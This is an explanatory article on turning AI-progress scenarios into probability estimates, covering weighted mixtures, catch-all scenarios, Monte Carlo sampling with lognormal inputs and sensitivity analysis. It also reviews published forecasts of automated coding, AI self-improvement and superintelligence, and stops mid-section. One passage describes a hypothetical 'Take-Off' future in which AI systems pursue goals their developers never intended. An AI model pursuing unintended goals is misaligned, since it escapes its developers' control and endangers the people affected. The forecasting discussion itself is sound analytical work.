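# Combining AI Scenarios into Probability Estimates

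## What must be true before scenarios can be given probabilities?

A scenario is a description of a possible future. Military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and oil companies and climate scientists later did the same. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to describe how fast AI systems might improve and what might follow. Some forecasters combine several scenarios into one figure, such as a 30% chance that AI reaches some milestone by 2030. They usually do this with a weighted average. The forecaster estimates the chance of the milestone under each scenario, multiplies each estimate by a weight, and adds up the products. Others write a small mathematical model of AI progress and run it many times with randomly drawn inputs, which is called Monte Carlo sampling. With either method, whether the result is a probability depends on what the scenarios are and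 what the weights mean.

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* defines a scenario as an account of conditions that might come about, written to help people make decisions when the future is uncertain. This definition covers both a ten-page narrative of the next decade and a single statement such as "world output grows by more than 4% a year until 2030". The statement picks out a set of outcomes, because anyone with the figures in 2031 could check whether it came true, but most narratives can't be checked this way.

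Probabilities assigned to AI scenarios are subjective. A subjective probability is a person's or group's degree of belief that something will happen, given what they know, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Meteorologists can learn the distribution of November temperatures at O'Hare Airport from repeated observation, but the 2030s will happen only once. Every probabilistic statement about them therefore involves judgement, as the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change* points out. Data, models and expert knowledge still inform that judgement, and the resulting numbers must obey the rules of probability.

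Engineers rely on such numbers to assess safety. Helton's *Probability, conditional probability and complementary cumulative distribution functions in performance assessment* describes safety assessments of an American radioactive waste repository in terms of two probability spaces, one for random events and one for subjective uncertainty. A probability space consists of the possible outcomes, a family of sets of those outcomes, and a probability for each set. In this framework, a narrative must be defined as a set of outcomes before it can be given a probability.

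### Stories and sets of outcomes

In a hypothetical AI scenario, a laboratory automates most of its own research in 2028, its government bans exports of the system, a rival state steals a copy, and unemployment among office workers doubles by 2030. The scenario comes true only if all four events happen. The chance of two events together is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the vertical bar means "given that". Because P(B | A) cannot exceed 1, adding a detail can never make a scenario more probable, and in practice it nearly always makes it less probable. If each detail has an 80% chance given all the earlier ones, a scenario with ten details has a probability of about 11%, and one with twenty has about 1%. Readers tend to find a more detailed scenario more probable, because a chain of causes makes a future easier to imagine. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

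A long, specific scenario therefore has, in the words of the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, a "vanishingly small probability". The same review describes two ways around this problem. First, a few deep uncertainties sometimes determine most of the other details. If fast AI progress brings heavy investment and job losses, adding them to the scenario lowers its probability only slightly. But often there is no way to test whether the details are so closely linked. Second, the details can be read loosely. A modeller may enter 4% growth because the software requires a number, while everyone understands it to mean "high growth". The probability then applies to a "thick slice" of futures that resemble this scenario more than any other in the set.

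A conditional forecast is a forecast of an outcome that assumes a given scenario or model holds. The forecast depends on whether the scenario is read as a single finished story or as a slice of possible futures. A milestone either arrives or doesn't in a finished story, so its probability given the story is 1 or 0. For a slice, the forecaster has to judge the probability across every future it contains, including many that would make dull stories, and the answer may be 60%. Forecasters can easily make the mistake of estimating the milestone's chance from one vivid story and applying that estimate to the whole slice.

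Battelle, an American research institute, used software that worked with combinations of outcomes from the start. Stephen Millett, who managed part of the software's development, described the method in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009). Analysts chose up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible states by a target year, and gave every state a starting probability. Experts then judged how each state would affect the others, and the program adjusted the probabilities and grouped the results into scenarios by how often they came up. Even with two states each, 24 factors allow more than 16 million combinations, so few single combinations have an appreciable probability, though a group of similar ones can. The software is useful for making the experts' judgements consistent, but the frequencies still come from their inputs, and it adds no evidence about the future.

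### The weighted sum

Suppose a forecaster divides the possible futures into three sets by the speed of AI progress and asks whether AI will reach some milestone by a fixed date. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Chance of the milestone by the date | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 1/3 | 20.0% |
| Middle | 25% | 1/3 | 8.3% |
| Slow | 5% | 1/3 | 1.7% |
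| All three | | 1 | 30.0% |

In symbols, with Y for the milestone, Sₖ for a scenario and wₖ for its weight:

P(Y) = Σ wₖ P(Y | Sₖ)

The result is a mixture, the weighted sum of the conditional forecasts. It works for dates as well as for yes-or-no questions. If Y means "the milestone comes before year t", calculating the sum for every t gives an overall distribution for the date. The forecaster can use this distribution to find a probability interval, a range that contains the outcome with a stated probability such as 80%.

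When exactly one scenario must occur and the weights are the scenarios' probabilities, the formula is a theorem, the law of total probability. The milestone can then arrive in the fast, middle or slow scenario. These cases are mutually exclusive, and each has probability P(Sₖ) × P(Y | Sₖ), so the probability of the milestone is their sum.

Without those conditions, the sum still produces a number, and the problem can't be detected from the number alone. A scenario's weight is just its share of the final estimate. In *Formalizing Scenario Analysis*, McBurney and Parsons (2002) allowed weights that need not add up to one and may represent cost or importance instead of likelihood, but they required the scenarios to be distinct to prevent double counting.

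Overlapping scenarios can cause large errors because the weighted sum counts the shared futures twice. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast scenario 40%, the middle one 50% and the slow one 30%, with 20% of the total probability in futures that fit both the fast and middle descriptions. The weighted sum puts the probability of a milestone at 38%. If the milestone has a 50% chance in the overlap, the sum has counted 10 percentage points twice, and the right answer is 28%. Scaling the weights down until they total 100% gives about 32%, which is still too high.

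Gaps in a list of scenarios are harder to see. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, call probabilities "ill-defined" when the scenarios fail to span the possibilities, and they suggest giving some probability to a "something else" scenario. This catch-all covers futures that no listed scenario or model describes. If the forecaster in the example keeps 10% for it and gives each named scenario 30%, the named scenarios contribute 27 percentage points to the milestone's probability and the catch-all contributes between 0 and 10. The total is between 27% and 37%, and the forecaster can narrow that range only by judging how likely the milestone is in a future that nobody has described. Even in nuclear waste safety, how to tell when a list is complete enough is an open question. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear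 Waste Repositories*, found no consensus on what comprehensiveness means.

### Spread within scenarios and between them

A mixture also shows how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which scenario will hold. Let X be a quantity such as the year of the milestone, with mean μₖ and variance σₖ² under scenario k, and overall mean μ. Then:

Var(X) = Σ wₖ σₖ² + Σ wₖ (μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the average variance within scenarios, and the second is the variance between them. Suppose two equally weighted scenarios put the milestone around 2030 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of one year. The variance within scenarios is 1 and the variance between them is 25, so the mixture has a standard deviation of about five years. Its mean is 2035, which is very improbable under either scenario. A forecaster who averaged the two narrow ranges would miss nearly all of the uncertainty.

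In the three-scenario example, the milestone counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The total variance is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, of which about 0.158 lies within scenarios and 0.052 between them. Learning which scenario will hold would remove only about a quarter of the variance on average.

This split is related to the distinction modellers draw between parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the values of a model's inputs while taking its form as given. Structural uncertainty means not knowing which equations, causes or orderings of events the model should contain. For example, AI forecasters often extrapolate an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A forecaster who assumes that the time horizon grows exponentially, but is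 unsure how many months it takes to double, has parameter uncertainty. A forecaster who is unsure whether the growth will stay exponential has structural uncertainty. Modellers often use scenarios to represent structural alternatives, with parameter uncertainty producing the spread within each. The correspondence is not exact, because two scenarios may share every equation and differ only in a growth rate.

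The spread between scenarios also depends on who chose them and why. A team that picks sharply contrasting futures to provoke discussion will produce a large spread. The spread measures uncertainty about the world only if the scenarios and their weights represent the possibilities fairly.

### A set built for testing policy

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is one such deliberately contrasting set. Its five narratives are grouped by what happens to AI capability. Progress slows in Slow Burn, where AI disrupts less than people expected, and in Open Frontier, where freely available models spread, along with their misuse. Progress continues in Augmented Growth, where labour markets adapt, and in Transformation Economy, where large numbers of office workers lose their jobs. In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and systems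 with goals their developers never intended pose severe risks.

Likelihood played little part in the selection of the scenarios. For the original set in 2023, officials took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed those they found implausible or incoherent, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. Those criteria can give a voter good reason to pick a scenario she thinks improbable. The 2026 edition keeps the general approach but has rewritten narratives and six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale. The scales allow 15,625 combinations of scores, and the five narratives represent five of them.

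The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. The real future will contain elements of each and may move from one to another. The scenarios assume no new intervention by the British government, so that officials can test interventions against them, and any probability given to a scenario would be conditional on that assumption. Estimating likelihood is outside the project's scope. A reader who gives each scenario 20% and applies the mixture formula will get a number with no clear meaning.

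The grouping by capability is close to a usable set, though. Its bands run from AI that beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, through AI that matches most humans at most of them, to AI that beats experts at nearly all. With a fixed date, a test and a rule for borderline cases, these bands could become sets of outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts roughly this kind of question. The bands would still need a catch-all. Even the lowest capability score in *AI Scenarios 2030* describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so no band covers a real standstill.

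The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* started with a set of categories that covered every future without overlap, but did not keep the full set. Its team defined nine yes-or-no conditions, several with explicit thresholds, such as AI agents able to speed up AI research at least threefold. These conditions give 512 combinations, and every future fits exactly one. The team then discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten narratives. The relevance filter is a problem for estimating probabilities because it can remove likely futures. For example, the team said it dropped futures with powerful, openly released models and no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because those futures were unlikely. Counting the remaining scenarios cannot recover the probability of the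 discarded ones.

### Why planners decline and users ask

The team at the Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods and decided against it, to keep attention on each future and the decisions that lead to it. Millett traces this position to Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and to Pierre Wack, who made scenario planning famous at Shell in the 1970s. Wack thought that executives relied too heavily on statistical forecasts, and that scenarios with numbers attached looked too much like those forecasts. His successors added that managers would prepare only for the likeliest case, that percentages suggest a precision nobody has, and that teams able to agree on a plausible story rarely agree on its probability. Climate researchers adopted the same practice. Under the definitions in the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the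 IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, projections may be probabilistic, while scenarios "do not ascribe likelihoods". The IPCC's earlier *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* had also deliberately given none.

Some of these objections are about management more than probability, and an organisation can reasonably act on them. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program discusses three deeper ones. First, a narrative's boundaries may be too vague for it to be given a probability, which is the problem of stories and sets again. The review's answer is to use rougher terms such as "more likely" where a percentage would be falsely precise. Second, publishing a probability may change the behaviour it describes, but so may publishing a scenario without one. Third, social change may be too hard to predict. Yet demographers and economists routinely publish probabilistic projections, and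 a forecaster who knows less can widen the range, though it may become too wide to be useful.

The most practical objection to assigning probabilities is that users need only know which scenarios are likely enough to worry about, and can then look for a policy that copes with all of them. That is enough for an official who wants to know whether a plan would survive Take-Off, but an official who must divide a fixed budget between protection against Take-Off and help for displaced workers also needs to know how likely each need is.

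Scenario planners make judgements of likelihood even when they assign no probabilities. Wheatcroft and colleagues observe that dropping a scenario as too unlikely is already such a judgement, and that decision-makers will want some idea of relative likelihood whatever the planners prefer. Millett, who ran more than 100 scenario projects and is not neutral about the method he used in most of them, reports that executives tend to favour the scenario that suits their company's culture and hopes. Asking them for probabilities makes them explain their reasoning. When developers supply no probabilities, users often invent their own, sometimes by counting the scenarios.

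The U.S. Climate Change Science Program concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario's main output is one quantity, and weakest when it is a rich narrative. It also finds that explicit likelihoods become more valuable as users grow more numerous and varied, since most of them will never be able to question the developers. The scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* are rich narratives, which weighs against giving them probabilities. But the Government Office for Science wrote them for every department and hopes that other governments and industry will use them too, which weighs in favor. By this reasoning, the five narratives are better left without percentages, but the three levels of capability they are based on could be given some, once someone had defined those levels precisely enough.

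## How does Monte Carlo sampling turn guesses about inputs into a probability interval?

The weighted sum needs a conditional forecast for every scenario, such as the 60% chance of the milestone under fast progress. A forecaster can estimate that number by judgment or calculate it by Monte Carlo sampling from a small model of how the milestone comes about. The spread of the results over thousands of runs gives the probability interval.

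*Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) for laboratories that measure physical quantities, divides the work into three stages. In formulation, the analyst chooses the output, the inputs it depends on, the equation that links them, and a probability distribution for each input. In propagation, the analyst uses the equation to derive the output's distribution from those of the inputs, and in summarising, reduces that distribution to an estimate and an interval. All of the analyst's knowledge enters during formulation, which mathematically fixes the output's distribution, so sampling is only a way to calculate it.

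### Choosing inputs and eliciting ranges

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI systems will reach some much longer time horizon than they have now. Her model is a single multiplication:

T = N × D

T is the number of months until the milestone, N is the number of times the time horizon must double, and D is the number of months each doubling takes. The figures in this example are illustrative.

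She puts the median of N at 8, with an 80% range from 5 to 12.8. Eight doublings would make the time horizon 256 times as long as today's, and her range runs from 32 times to about 7,000 times. For D, she gives a median of 4 months and an 80% range from 2 to 8 months. In both cases, she leaves a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above.

Experts often give a low and a high value without saying how sure they are that the true value lies between them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore ask for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence in that range. If an expert is 50% confident in a range of 2 to 8 months, rather than 80%, the fitted distribution has to be nearly twice as wide on a logarithmic scale.

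### Fitting a lognormal distribution

The computer needs a whole distribution to draw from, but the forecaster has supplied only three points on it, so she has to choose a shape. If she knew only a lower and an upper limit, OIML would have her use a rectangular distribution, in which every value between the limits is equally likely. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), suggests trying a lognormal distribution for a quantity that is the product of many other factors. The lognormal also suits a doubling time because it never produces a negative value and treats half the median and twice the median as equally far from it, which is how people tend to think about rates of growth.

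A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two numbers determine the curve: the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the logarithm. The mean comes straight from the median:

μ = ln(median)

In any normal distribution, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.2816 standard deviations either side of the mean. The distance between them is therefore 2.563 standard deviations, and if q₁₀ and q₉₀ are the two ends of the 80% range,

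σ = ln(q₉₀ / q₁₀) / 2.563

For the doubling time, σ = ln(8/2) / 2.563 = 0.541. For the number of doublings, σ = ln(12.8/5) / 2.563 = 0.367. For a 90% range, the divisor would be 3.290 instead.

A lognormal fits the three points exactly only if the square of the median equals the product of the two ends. Here 5 × 12.8 = 64 = 8² and 2 × 8 = 16 = 4², so both inputs fit. If the forecaster had given 5 to 15 doublings around a median of 8, no lognormal would fit all three points. She would have to decide which number she trusts least, or use a more flexible distribution.

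### Drawing values and reading off the interval

For each draw, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each input and treats it as a percentile. It looks up the value at that percentile of the fitted distribution and puts the two values through the model. Four draws might look like this:

| Percentile drawn for N | Doublings | Percentile drawn for D | Months per doubling | Months to milestone |
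|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30th | 6.60 | 80th | 6.31 | 42 |
| 90th | 12.80 | 20th | 2.54 | 32 |
| 55th | 8.38 | 5th | 1.64 | 14 |
| 75th | 10.25 | 95th | 9.74 | 100 |

After 10,000 draws, the forecaster sorts the results from shortest to longest. The 1,000th result is her estimate of the 10th percentile, and the 9,000th is her estimate of the 90th. These are about 14 and 74 months, with a median of 32. She can answer other questions from the same list. About 33% of the draws reach the milestone within 24 months, and about 17% take more than five years.

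This example is simple enough to check without a computer. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the sum of two independent normal quantities is normal, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances. The logarithm of T therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.367² + 0.541²) = 0.653. The 80% interval for T runs from 32 / e^(1.2816 × 0.653) to 32 × e^(1.2816 × 0.653), or 13.9 to 73.9 months. Most forecasting models can't be solved this way. Once the forecaster adds a delay for building data centres, or a rule that progress speeds up after some threshold, she generally has to simulate.

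Multiplying the low ends and the high ends together gives 10 to 102 months, which is too wide for an 80% interval. If the inputs are independent, few draws have both a very high N and a very high D, so this range would contain the result about 92% of the time.

Even with the distribution settled, "the 80% interval" is ambiguous. The interval from 14 to 74 months leaves 10% of the probability on each side. OIML also describes the shortest interval with the stated probability, which differs from the first kind when the distribution is lopsided. In this example, the shortest 80% interval runs from about 8 to 57 months. Both are correct 80% intervals, so a forecaster should say which one she is reporting.

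### Why the mean is later than the median

The draws have a median of 32 months and a mean of about 40. Long draws pull the mean up because they can exceed the median by any amount, while short draws can fall at most 32 months below it. About 37% of the draws are longer than the mean, and the distribution peaks at about 21 months.

Forecasters sometimes use "expected date" for whichever of these figures they happen to calculate. The median is better for showing the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. For some budgets, the mean is the right figure. If a government plans to spend $1 million a month on a programme until the milestone arrives, its expected bill is about $40 million.

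In this model, multiplying the two median inputs gives the median output because the output is a product of lognormals, but this doesn't hold for models in general. A single calculation can also differ from the simulated median when a forecaster's preferred values are not in the middle of the ranges she samples. In Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, one key ratio is 3.45 at the preferred inputs but has a median of 2.01 across the simulated draws. EPA recommends reporting the single calculation alongside the simulation so that readers can see such a gap and ask about it.

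### When the inputs move together

So far the draws for N and D have been independent, but a forecaster may have good reason to correlate them. The correlation could be positive if AI research turns out to be harder than she thinks, because the milestone may need more doublings and each one may take longer. It could also be negative if the test is built from tasks that suit AI systems, because doublings might be very fast but more of them might be needed before the systems can do ordinary work.

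To include a correlation ρ between the logarithms, the computer draws two independent values, z₁ and z₂, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then calculates:

N = 8 × e^(0.367 z₁)

D = 4 × e^(0.541 (ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂))

Each input keeps exactly the distribution that the forecaster gave it. Only the pairing changes. The variance of the logarithm of T gains an extra term, 2ρ × 0.367 × 0.541, and the interval changes as follows:

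| Correlation between the logarithms | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 32 months | 17 to 59 months |
| 0 | 32 months | 14 to 74 months |
| 0.5 | 32 months | 12 to 88 months |
| 1 | 32 months | 10 to 102 months |

The last row shows the interval you get by multiplying the inputs' low ends together and their high ends together. Anyone who does this assumes, probably without noticing, that the inputs are perfectly correlated.

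The method extends to other distributions through a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one while leaving each unchanged. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses copulas to represent failures that spread between the stages of a business process. Extreme values are more likely to occur together under some copulas than under others, so two models with the same overall correlation can have different worst cases.

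Forecasters rarely have the data to estimate such a correlation. In that case, EPA advises trying a range of assumed dependencies and reporting how much the results change, as the table does. Tucker, Ginzburg, Oberkampf and their colleagues review ways to calculate bounds on the output under a specified model of the dependence. Rewriting the model can sometimes remove the problem. If one cause, such as the difficulty of research, drives both inputs, the forecaster can make it an input of its own and let N and D depend on it. She then has to estimate how strongly each depends on it, which is usually easier than estimating the correlation.

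### Which input matters most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the output. The simplest version is to fix one input and see how much the interval shrinks. If the forecaster learned that the doubling time was exactly 4 months, her interval would narrow from 14–74 months to 20–51 months. Learning that the milestone needed exactly 8 doublings would narrow it only to 16–64 months, so she would gain more from better evidence on the doubling time.

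The Sobol index puts this on a common scale by giving the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned one input exactly. For T measured in months and independent inputs, the index is 64% for the doubling time and 27% for the number of doublings. The remaining 9% comes from the interaction between them, because an extra doubling adds more time when doublings are slow. On a logarithmic scale there is no interaction, and the shares are 69% and 31%.

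In *Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, Helton and Davis review simpler tools, including scatterplots and rank correlations, that work on the draws a forecaster already has. For a small model, plotting each input against the output is often enough, and the plot can show a threshold or a bend that a single index would hide.

The Sobol indices depend on the ranges the forecaster supplied. An input with a range that is much too narrow will look unimportant even if the result depends heavily on it. EPA also uses "sensitivity" more broadly, for how conclusions change under different data, assumptions or models, and recommends testing plausible alternative models before choosing one. A Sobol index calculated inside a single model can't show how the conclusions would change under another model.

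### How many draws are enough

A second run with new random numbers gives slightly different results. This sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. In the doubling-time example, the estimate of the 90th percentile has a standard error of about 8 months with 100 draws, 0.8 months with 10,000, and 0.08 months with a million. The median needs fewer draws to stabilize because far more of them land near it. EPA advises running more draws than seem necessary and repeating the simulation with separate sets of random numbers to check that the tails are stable.

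Latin hypercube sampling can give the same precision with fewer draws. To make five draws, the computer divides each input's distribution into five slices of equal probability. For the doubling time, the slices are below 2.5 months, 2.5 to 3.5, 3.5 to 4.6, 4.6 to 6.3, and above 6.3. The computer draws one value from each slice, does the same for the number of doublings, and pairs the two sets at random. Five ordinary random draws would cover all five slices of one input only about 4% of the time.

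*Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2022) presents two theorems on how Latin hypercube sampling affects the sampling variance of an average. If the output always rises, or always falls, as each input rises, the variance is no larger than with random draws. With many draws, Latin hypercube sampling also removes almost all of the variance due to the inputs' separate effects and leaves the part due to interactions. In the example, interactions account for about 9% of the variance of T, so the forecaster could estimate the mean with about one eleventh as many draws. The reduction is smaller, roughly threefold, for a yes-or-no question such as whether the milestone comes within 24 months.

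The method does not guarantee a gain for every model and sample size, as *Refined Stratified Sampling for efficient Monte Carlo based uncertainty quantification* (2015) points out. With few draws, the random pairing can happen to put high values of one input with high values of another, creating a correlation the forecaster never intended. The basic algorithm also assumes independent inputs, and *Least Squares Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2017), a review of sampling strategies, refers readers with correlated inputs to modified versions. The method is worth this trouble when each run of the model takes minutes or hours, but for a model that only multiplies two numbers, a million ordinary draws take about a second.

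### Errors that more draws cannot fix

More draws reduce only sampling error. Suppose the forecaster put the median doubling time at 4 months, but a careful reading of the evidence would have put it at 6. The median result should then have been 48 months, but a million draws from the forecaster's distribution will still give a median of about 32, with less sampling error than a thousand draws would have.

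Ranges that are too narrow cause a similar problem. Suppose experts give 80% ranges, but ranges like theirs contain the truth only half the time. Treating 5–12.8 and 2–8 as 50% ranges and refitting both inputs gives an 80% interval for the milestone of about 7 to 157 months. EPA warns that distributions based mainly on expert judgement may be considerably biased, and that readers may mistake them for distributions based on data unless the analyst says where they came from. That mistake is easier to make when the result is shown as a smooth curve from 200,000 draws.

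The tails are the hardest part to get right, because the forecaster's three numbers don't determine the shape of the distribution outside the 80% range. The next table compares three distributions for the doubling time, all with a median of 4 months and an 80% range of 2 to 8 months. The number of doublings stays lognormal and independent. The log-uniform distribution is flat on a logarithmic scale and drops to zero at both ends. The log-t distribution, with three degrees of freedom, resembles the lognormal in the middle but has much heavier tails.

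| Distribution of the doubling time | Its 99th percentile | 80% interval for the milestone | Chance of more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 9 months | 14 to 72 months | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Lognormal | 14 months | 14 to 74 months | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Log-t | 27 months | 14 to 75 months | about 1 in 100 |

The interval barely changes, which fits EPA's observation that the range of a model's output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on the exact shapes of their distributions. But the chance of a very long wait differs by a factor of about 200. A forecaster can reasonably report an 80% interval from inputs like these, but the 1-in-1,000 figure comes almost entirely from her choice of curve. The mean also depends on that choice. It is infinite under the log-t distribution, so the average of the draws never converges, although the median and the interval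 do.

If the forecaster has a particular reason to expect extreme values, she can model them directly. Perrier does this for rare AI failures by drawing from a heavy-tailed distribution with a small probability ε and from an ordinary one the rest of the time. In the doubling-time example, she might allow a 5% chance that progress nearly stalls, in which case the median doubling time would be 24 months. This raises the upper end of the interval from 74 to 89 months and the chance of waiting more than 20 years to about 2%. The 5% is still her judgment, but readers can see it and dispute it.

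### What the interval means

The equation, the two input distributions and their independence together imply an 80% probability that the milestone arrives between 14 and 74 months from now, so the interval is justified only if all of these assumptions are. In particular, every draw uses a doubling time that stays constant until the milestone, so the interval doesn't allow for the trend speeding up or slowing down.

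In Tadepalli's simulations, 49% of 200,000 draws produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more computing hardware or human researchers. He writes that this share "is not the probability" of such an explosion, because he chose the input distributions to span the published evidence. He also considers the data too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model is taken literally.

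A Monte Carlo simulation thus produces a conditional forecast, which the forecaster can include in the weighted sum like any other. Suppose she gives a 70% probability to the doubling model being roughly right. The model's 33% chance of the milestone within 24 months then contributes about 23 percentage points to her overall probability. The remaining 30% is her catch-all, which adds between 0 and 30 points.

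## How has the method been used to forecast AI capabilities and harms?

Forecasters have used Monte Carlo sampling to estimate when AI could do most human work, whether AI research could speed itself up, and how much damage AI might do. They took their input distributions from sources including one author's beliefs, measured trends, a volunteer survey and a panel of experts. The meaning of each result depends heavily on where its inputs came from and on what the model leaves out.

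### From computing power to full automation

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, published Tom Davidson's model for estimating when AI takeoff would come and how long it would last. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human tasks to doing all of them.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast of the same kind, Davidson's model starts from the amount of computation a developer would need to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson based this amount on comparisons with the human brain, as Ajeya Cotra had in her biological anchors report of 2020. His median was about 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2022. The rest of the model is a feedback loop:

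1. The model multiplies the computation used in training by the efficiency of the software. The product is called effective compute.
2. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks in software and hardware research. The share rises from 20% to 100% across a gap that Davidson had to estimate.
3. The automated share, together with the computing power for running AI researchers and experiments, determines the total research effort.
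4. An equation from growth economics turns that effort into better software, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Davidson based the input distributions on his own beliefs. In his published sampling run, 89% of draws reached full automation of the economy before 2100. The median year for AGI was 2043. AGI arrived before about 2029 in a tenth of the draws, and in 2100 or later in at least a tenth. The 11% of draws without full automation by 2100 come from the same equations with less favourable inputs, so they are not a catch-all for possibilities outside the model. Davidson assumed in every draw that enough effective compute produces AGI.

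The run also shows why forecasters shouldn't subtract median dates to estimate the time between milestones. The median year was 2038 for 20% automation and 2043 for 100% automation, a difference of five years. But the median time between the two was only 2.9 years, because the draw with the median date for one milestone is usually not the draw with the median date for the other. Subtracting the dates would overstate the typical takeoff time by about 70%. The mean is even less reliable here. The run gives a mean AGI year of 2051, but so many draws have no AGI date before 2100 that the mean depends on which date the software assigns to them.

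Davidson's model put AGI in 2040 when run once with his preferred settings. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Only about a fifth of Davidson's original draws had AGI arriving that early.

### From time horizons to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project argues that benchmark results are now better evidence of when AGI will arrive than comparisons with the brain are. Its December 2025 model uses benchmark results to forecast when AI will automate coding, then AI research as a whole, and how soon superintelligence would follow.

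The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace an AI project's entire coding staff. The forecasters start from the time horizons that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures on software and research tasks. They extend the trend and guess which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. They then allow for three ways the trend could change. Growth in computing power, investment and staff may slow. AI may increasingly speed up the research that improves it. And even without that speedup, the trend may be faster than exponential, because an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches.

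In the second stage, AI improves its research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all AI research without people and whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how fast that taste improves afterward. Further increases in coding speed help less and less, because experiments still need scarce computing power.

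In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project defines this as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. In the fastest draws, research taste usually improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each doubling of capability then takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence can arrive within months. In other draws, the acceleration fades and superintelligence is delayed until more computing power is available.

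Only some of the model's inputs rest on data, and the forecasters call the rest intuitive guesses. The trend in time horizons is measured, but the time horizon of an Automated Coder is a guess. If time horizons doubled every four months, raising that guess tenfold would delay the milestone by about 13 months. The forecasters also say that AI's current effect on research speed is unclear and that their conversion from research skill to general ability is very rough. Visitors to the model's website can change any of these values.

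The forecasters then adjust the model's output to get their overall forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own inputs and made these changes:

| Quantity | Model output | Lifland's overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within 1 year of an Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
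| Superintelligence within 3 years of an Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the Automated Coder later mainly because the model may contain unnoticed mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress more than it does in the model. He had made a similar adjustment to the output of the group's earlier AI 2027 timelines model, and he now thinks he was right to. He adjusted the takeoff toward a faster one because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. These could supply enough computing power to reach superintelligence within three years, even if better research taste alone could not keep progress accelerating.

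The change from 43% to 60% makes more sense as a correction to the conditional forecast than as a catch-all for futures the model leaves out, because the missing causes would operate in the futures it does describe. With a catch-all, if Lifland gave the model a weight of 70%, superintelligence within three years would have to be almost certain in all the remaining futures to bring the total to 60%.

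Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, was unsure whether his overall forecast should be earlier or later than the model's. He mostly followed the model but gave some weight to his intuition that an Automated Coder was no more than five years away. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates, because so few people had studied how AI might automate AI research.

The group also gives some weight to simpler methods, such as extrapolating the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. Nobody expects revenue to follow that trend exactly, and it isn't clear what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

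### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Tadepalli studies only the feedback loop, holding computing hardware and the number of human researchers constant. Each draw from his model shows whether AI progress keeps accelerating, but the model gives no dates.

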